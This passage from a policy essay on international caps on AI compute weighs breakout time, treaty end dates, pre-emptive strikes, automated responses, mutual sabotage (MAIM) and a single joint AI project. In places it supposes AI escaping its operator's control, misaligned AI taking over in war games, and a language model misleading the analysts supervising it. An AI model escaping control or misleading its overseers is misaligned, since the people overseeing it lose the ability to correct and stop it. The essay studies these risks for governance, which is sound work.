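One war game that Kokotajlo described supports his concern about very strict limits. The players restricted compute heavily but did not make research transparent, and after several years they had made little progress on alignment. A new US administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. Something similar happened in roughly two of about ten games that began with a deal like Plan A. These games show how a long pause could be wasted, but their results depend heavily on what the players and organisers believed.

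*Plan A by AI 2040* questions whether a faster intelligence explosion would be much more dangerous, since the risk also depends on how well people understand alignment by then. That may be true of the risk of losing control to AI, but it is less reassuring about the risk from a rival government, because other governments cannot respond to a three-day breakout however well they understand the technology.

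Scarce chips therefore seem safer, provided that members can also slow secret research. Forethought adds that starting with few chips is easier to reverse, because governments can build more if monitoring works well. If they started with many, they would have to destroy valuable data centres and factories to change course.

### When the agreement should end

Most proposals treat the cap as temporary, but few explain how it would end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) looked at earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that specified what members had to achieve before the treaty ended. Some had a fixed term instead. The 1991 START treaty, which limited American and Soviet nuclear forces, ran for 15 years with an option to extend by five.

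A fixed term can make a cap more stable if the term ends before the members stop supporting the cap. In Gan's main example, both countries want to keep the cap until month 18.9. Under an 18-month agreement, each would prefer complying to racing throughout the term and could expect the same of the other. A follower that began to cheat at month 12 would need 8.6 months to overtake the leader, but the agreement would end six months later. Under a permanent agreement, both countries could foresee when their support would end, and each would have a reason to leave shortly before the other.

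Finke warns that if an agreement has a known end date, developers who expect it to lapse could use its last months to prepare for a race. Members might have to restrict those preparations too, which would make the agreement harder to enforce. An end date therefore works best if both sides expect a new agreement to follow.

Finke recommends a first term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. These conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

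Five years may be too long if the number of chips keeps growing, since support in Gan's model lasts only about three years even with the slow growth expected late in Plan A. Members could plan an earlier review, or make support last longer with fewer chips, cheaper monitoring or verified safety research.

Finke would also let a member withdraw after extraordinary events on four months' notice, rather than the 12 months in MIRI's draft. Finke bases the four months on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If a country outside the agreement suddenly acquired enough chips to compete, members could leave in time to stay ahead. But short notice gives the other members less warning. If they take five months to respond, their response comes a month after the withdrawal takes effect.

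Conditions for lifting a cap are hard to write because the most relevant ones are the hardest to check. Scher and colleagues suggest requiring an alignment field with years of proven success, expert agreement that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a carefully monitored global AI project. Finke notes that governments might disagree with the experts, and that any country required to take part in the global project could prevent the cap from being lifted. A simpler condition, such as a period without serious AI accidents, would give people who wanted to keep the cap an incentive for sabotage.

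Alexander argues that members should achieve their aims within a decade or two. Political relations may worsen, a hidden project may catch up, and better chips and algorithms may eventually let anyone train a dangerous system on modest hardware. The participant who favoured dismantling the chip industry was more patient and hoped that in a century the great powers might be as friendly as France and Germany are now.

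If alignment is still unsolved when the term ends, Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely, but by then the dangers Alexander lists would be greater. Members must agree to Finke's extension, so a country that expects to win a race could veto it. Extending the cap automatically would remove that veto, but the same country could still withdraw or cheat. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might eventually have to choose between the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence first and the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves.

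## What happens as breakout time nears zero, and whether a single developer avoids it

Fewer chips and restricted research can lengthen breakout time, but automated research could still shorten it to weeks or days. In Gan's model, the monitoring needed to deter a breach is inversely proportional to the response window, so it grows without limit as the window approaches zero. Under Gan's payoffs, inspectors would have to find a breach within 18 days on average if the window is one week, and within about two and a half days if it is one day. Governments that cannot monitor each other that closely can strike before a breach begins, let machines respond to it, or trust their rivals.

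### Striking early

Suppose a government loses 20 units if it attacks a rival's data centres, whether or not the rival was cheating, and 100 if the rival's breakout succeeds. The government suspects a breach. If it waits and the suspicion is right, it may still notice in time to attack, or it may lose 100. The table shows how likely a breach has to be before attacking at once leads to a smaller loss, on average, than waiting.

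| Chance of still stopping a breakout after waiting | Attack now if a breach is more likely than |
|---|---|
| 90% | 71% |
| 50% | 33% |
| None | 20% |

The government dislikes war equally in every row, and it attacks on weaker evidence only because waiting has become less useful. Its rival can do the same calculation. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a spiral that could follow, in which each side expects to be attacked if it seems close to superintelligence and so wants to attack first. Schelling feared a similar spiral in a nuclear rearmament crisis.

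Weak evidence is often wrong. In spring 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model to produce an intelligence report that wrongly identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that the model misled people who were directly supervising it. A government usually has some time to check a report about a ship at sea, but if it had only one day to respond, it might have to act on the first report it receives.

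### Automating the response

People are slow to respond even when the danger is at home. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley et al., 2026) concludes that US officials could not quickly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. If the company refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court. Even after losing grid power, the site could keep running on backup generators and batteries, as data centres did with on-site power in two recent cases.

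Warnings can travel much faster than that. In 1959, the US government set up CRITIC, a system for urgent intelligence. Within a year, it had cut the time such reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). Most of the response delay therefore comes from deciding and acting, which makes automation tempting. AI systems that destroyed a rival's data centres without waiting for human approval, as Forethought suggested, could decide and act within minutes.

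But a shorter window requires more frequent checks, and each check is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose the chance is one in a million per check. A system that checks once a month would raise a false alarm about every 83,000 years, one that checks every hour about every 114 years, and one that checks every minute about every two years. These figures are rough because successive checks would not be independent. Still, a system that must react within minutes must be far more reliable than one that can take a month.

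In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported it as a malfunction, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. With an automated response, no person would make that judgment. If both countries automated their responses, a false alarm in one system would trigger real sabotage, which the other system would correctly classify as an attack.

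The danger depends on what the automated system can do. A false alarm interrupts service for a few hours if the system only withholds the codes that keep a rival's chips running, but the mistake is permanent if it launches missiles. Aarne and Petrie preferred limits built into chips over monitoring if a breakout might take only hours. Such limits need no response unless somebody gets around them.

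### Trust, punishment and resilience

Without early strikes or automation, members have to rely on their rivals' restraint. This might work while every government believes that whoever builds superintelligence will lose control of it. It stops working once one government becomes confident that it can keep control, and the others may not know when that happens.

Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes a public agreement that anyone who defects should suffer more than they gained. The punishment could come later, so it might deter defection even when no response can arrive in time. Manheim adds that the agreement would show a future superintelligence how to remedy the defection that created it. But a country with a decisive lead is, by definition, very hard for others to punish. The threat would then depend on the defector's own AI putting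 the agreement above its maker's orders, which nobody can count on.

Countries could also make a sudden lead less useful. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter a rival's rapidly improving AI weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. If better defences increase the lead a defector needs from three months to twelve, breakout takes longer even though research is just as fast. However, a country that protects its AI projects against attack also makes it harder for others to stop it from cheating.

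### A short window and no window

The response window can disappear while a breakout still takes months, as the table shows.

| Breakout time | Response delay | Response window |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 5 months | 7 months |
| 3 months | 5 months | None |
| 3 months | 2 weeks | 2.5 months |
| 1 day | 2 weeks | None |
| 1 day | 1 hour, automated | 23 hours |

Members can still deter a breach when the window is 23 hours, if they can carry out extremely intensive monitoring. If there is no window, the only remedies are to respond faster or to slow the breakout.

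Breakout time probably cannot reach zero, because a defector that starts from permitted models still has to run experiments, train a successor and use it to gain power over its rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, write that most projections allow months to years between fully automated research and superintelligence. They were replying partly to David Abecassis of MIRI, who thought it might take only days or weeks. Forethought's estimate of less than a day in 2040 assumes an enormous stock of chips. Building weapons would take even longer.

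Breakout time is closest to zero when a member has secretly kept or stolen a forbidden model, because the member then needs only enough chips to run the model and a way to use it.

*AI breakout time*, an essay from September 2026, proposes avoiding this by setting the cap so that dangerous capabilities stay at least two to three years away, and lowering it if algorithms improve. The essay argues that it is better to aim for three years and get one than to aim for one year and get four months. It estimates that fully automated AI research is only one to two years away at the current pace, so members would have to delete some existing models, probably including GPT-6, or cut their chips sharply. Deletion has limited value because anyone can keep a copy of the best open models, which the essay estimates are only six to eight months behind.

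### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect governments to restrain one another even without a treaty. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that seeks dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin by secretly degrading its training runs, then move to open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres or their power plants. If every government expects this, none should start such a project. To make the threat safer, governments would explain these steps in advance, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside.

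The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM a state acts before its rival finishes. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that the arrangement is stable only if each side can see the other's projects well enough and can sabotage them, and that governments could improve both abilities.

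In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective. They think MAIM lacks four, including a clear line that triggers a response and an attack that everyone can see coming, and may lack the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this is the wrong test, since sabotage can stop a project even if nobody knows who did it.

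On either view, governments may struggle to see how far a rival has progressed. They can count its chips and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter more. AI Frontiers gives the example of DeepSeek's R1, which surprised senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. A government might miss a breakthrough like that, or sabotage a rival that was buying chips for an ordinary cloud service. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would provoke attacks in any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM would reduce the danger through inspections and talks. But MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by Abecassis, argues that the original proposal is circular, because governments would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but may not know when to carry out the threat without those inspections.

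The two sides also disagree about vague threats. The United States has suggested that it might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this shows a threat can deter without a precise limit, because no rival has tried to find out where the limit is. Wildeford and Delaney count the same threat against MAIM, because China might not dare to attack an American AI project. Both could be right, in which case vague threats would deter sabotage as well as breakout.

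Sabotage might also fail to stop the project. Developers can return to a saved copy of a damaged model, and MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Losing 11% of a million H100-equivalents would lengthen a 9.5-month training run to 10.7 months. In the war games Abecassis had seen, sabotage slowed both countries' projects but never stopped them. Hendrycks and Khoja are more confident in sabotage, because large data centres are hard to bury and states could block the supply of AI hardware for months or years.

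Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) make a simpler objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They argue that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a determined country would have to spend heavily on protection, and might choose safer methods if rivals threatened to sabotage only projects that used the riskiest ones. These are good reasons to expect a slower race, but the purpose of a cap is to prevent a race altogether.

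### Why a fast breakout weakens sabotage too

Sabotage, like any other response, has to take effect before the breakout is over, so a faster breakout leaves less time to try milder options first. Suppose covert sabotage, an open cyberattack, an attack on the power supply and a missile strike each take three weeks to carry out and assess. If a breakout takes six months, a government can try all four in turn, giving its rival three chances to back down before the missile strike. If it takes four weeks, the government has time for only one, and has reason to choose the missile strike because it is the most likely to work.

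*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a similar danger if AI projects become very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage. Deterrence would then depend entirely on the threat of missile attacks, which would make it dangerously unstable.

The obvious remedy is to act earlier. Hendrycks gave fully automated AI research as an example of what should trigger sabotage, but MIRI considers that about the last point at which anyone could react. It would prefer to act when a country starts making advanced chips or gathers enough of them for frontier AI. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that governments might need earlier limits with wider margins, backed by inspections. With those changes, MAIM becomes a way to enforce a cap and, like any cap, depends on a long breakout time.

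### The argument for a single developer

If rivals can all break out too quickly for anyone to respond, perhaps only one body should be able to build the most advanced AI. The argument runs as follows:

1. Sufficiently advanced AI would give whoever built it first a decisive lead.
2. Under a cap, several rivals keep the chips and skills to build it.
3. Better algorithms and automated research will eventually make a breakout faster than any response.
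4. No threat can then deter a breach, and each rival has reason to go first.
5. A stable arrangement therefore leaves only one body with the capability.

Even if the first four claims are true, they show only that at most one party can safely have the capability. A world where nobody had it would be just as stable, and that is the aim of the proposal to dismantle the chip industry. The claim that breakout will outpace any response is also uncertain, because members could slow breakout by keeping chips scarce or speed up the response by automating part of it.

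Bostrom calls the most general version of a single authority a singleton. In *What Is a Singleton?* (2006), he defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent threats to its supremacy. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. A singleton could end arms races because it would have no rivals, but a bad one might be impossible to remove.

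A joint AI project would have a narrower monopoly. In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, the only institution in the world that would be allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all other advanced AI development, support the consortium together and share the benefits. Companies could still build specialised systems. The proposal does not address whether governments would agree to this.

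### Outsiders and the monopoly's margin

Even with a monopoly, everyone outside the project has to accept a cap. If outsiders keep large numbers of chips, they can break out just as parties to an ordinary cap could. Inspectors would still have to search for hidden data centres.

Defenders of a monopoly reply that it could keep far more compute than any defector. Suppose the joint project has 10 million H100-equivalents, a hidden site has 100,000, and training a dangerous system takes 10^28 FLOP. The project could train the system in 29 days, while the hidden site would need 7.9 years, so the project would finish first even if it started seven years later. Two equal rivals under a cap have no such advantage over each other, so the monopoly is much safer in this case.

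The project's margin over a defector has limits, though. If the defector alone found a method 100 times as efficient, it could match the project. A hidden system could also cause a catastrophe however large the project is, as Scher and colleagues warned. And if the project stays ahead by building superintelligence itself, the margin doesn't make that system safe, so everyone depends on the project's ability to control it.

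### Hosts and insiders

The project's data centres have to be in some country's territory. If they are all in one country, its government could seize the chips and the finished models together, leaving it with almost no breakout time. If they are split equally among four countries, a country that seizes its own site gets a quarter of the chips. The other three have three times as much compute if they stay united, but the defector may have the same models. This four-way split resembles the Acheson-Lilienthal balance of plants, and it restores the shared latency that the monopoly was supposed to remove.

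The people who run the project could also take control of it. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a single project under the US government and recommends internal auditors, protection for whistleblowers, a plan for responding to attempted power grabs, and a board with legally binding authority. The board, which would include technical experts, would have to approve key decisions, such as training a new model or giving an AI system more permissions. Some teams would manage risks and others would measure them, so that nobody judged their own work.

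These measures would help, but unlike a country that breaks a cap, insiders already have the most capable AI in the world, and no rival project could restart in response. Other insiders would have to notice and stop them, perhaps within hours. They would have to act just as quickly if the project's AI escaped control. An international board might make a takeover by one government less likely, but its members could disagree for months about a danger that needed an immediate decision.

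### The Baruch Plan and the transition

The period before a monopoly exists may be the most dangerous. If one country tries to create one alone, others will see the kind of bid for dominance that MAIM is meant to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants an American project to prepare for sabotage and military threats as it nears completion. Its leaders would also need a plan for using their advantage that avoids violence, leaves rivals sovereign and does not provoke them to retaliate. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that such a plan may be impossible, in which case the project should put diplomacy ahead of gaining an advantage.

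To create the monopoly together, rivals must give up their own projects before they know whether the joint one will work. Governments faced this problem in June 1946, when the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a version of the Acheson-Lilienthal plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, and no country could veto punishment for a violation. The United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but only after the system of control was working.

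Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months, and work out the controls later. In July, while the talks continued, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll. The commission approved the American proposals that December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

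Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, found that a frightening technology can win broad support for radical plans, but that this support may be tenuous or cynical. They also thought that secrecy could do harm and that policymaking looked more like muddling through than grand strategy. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and give up its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check for a secret Soviet programme. Stalin might have rejected any plan that stopped the Soviet bomb, so a better sequence of steps might not have saved the talks.

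A joint AI project would have a similar problem with chips. Suppose the leading country has 80% of the world's compute, as the United States does before the deal in Plan A, and every country hands over its chips at the same rate. The project would have less compute than the leader still held until the countries had handed over 44% of their chips. Until then, the leader could break away and outpace the project, while its rivals would have fewer chips than when they joined. If the leader handed over its chips first, it would bear the risk instead.

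Governments negotiating a cap on AI would have less time than those negotiating over nuclear weapons in 1946. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb 38 months after Baruch's speech, and the negotiators had still not reached an agreement. In Gan's main example, a follower in AI needs only 12 months to catch up with a leader that pauses, so a leader that stopped work during negotiations could lose its lead long before they ended.
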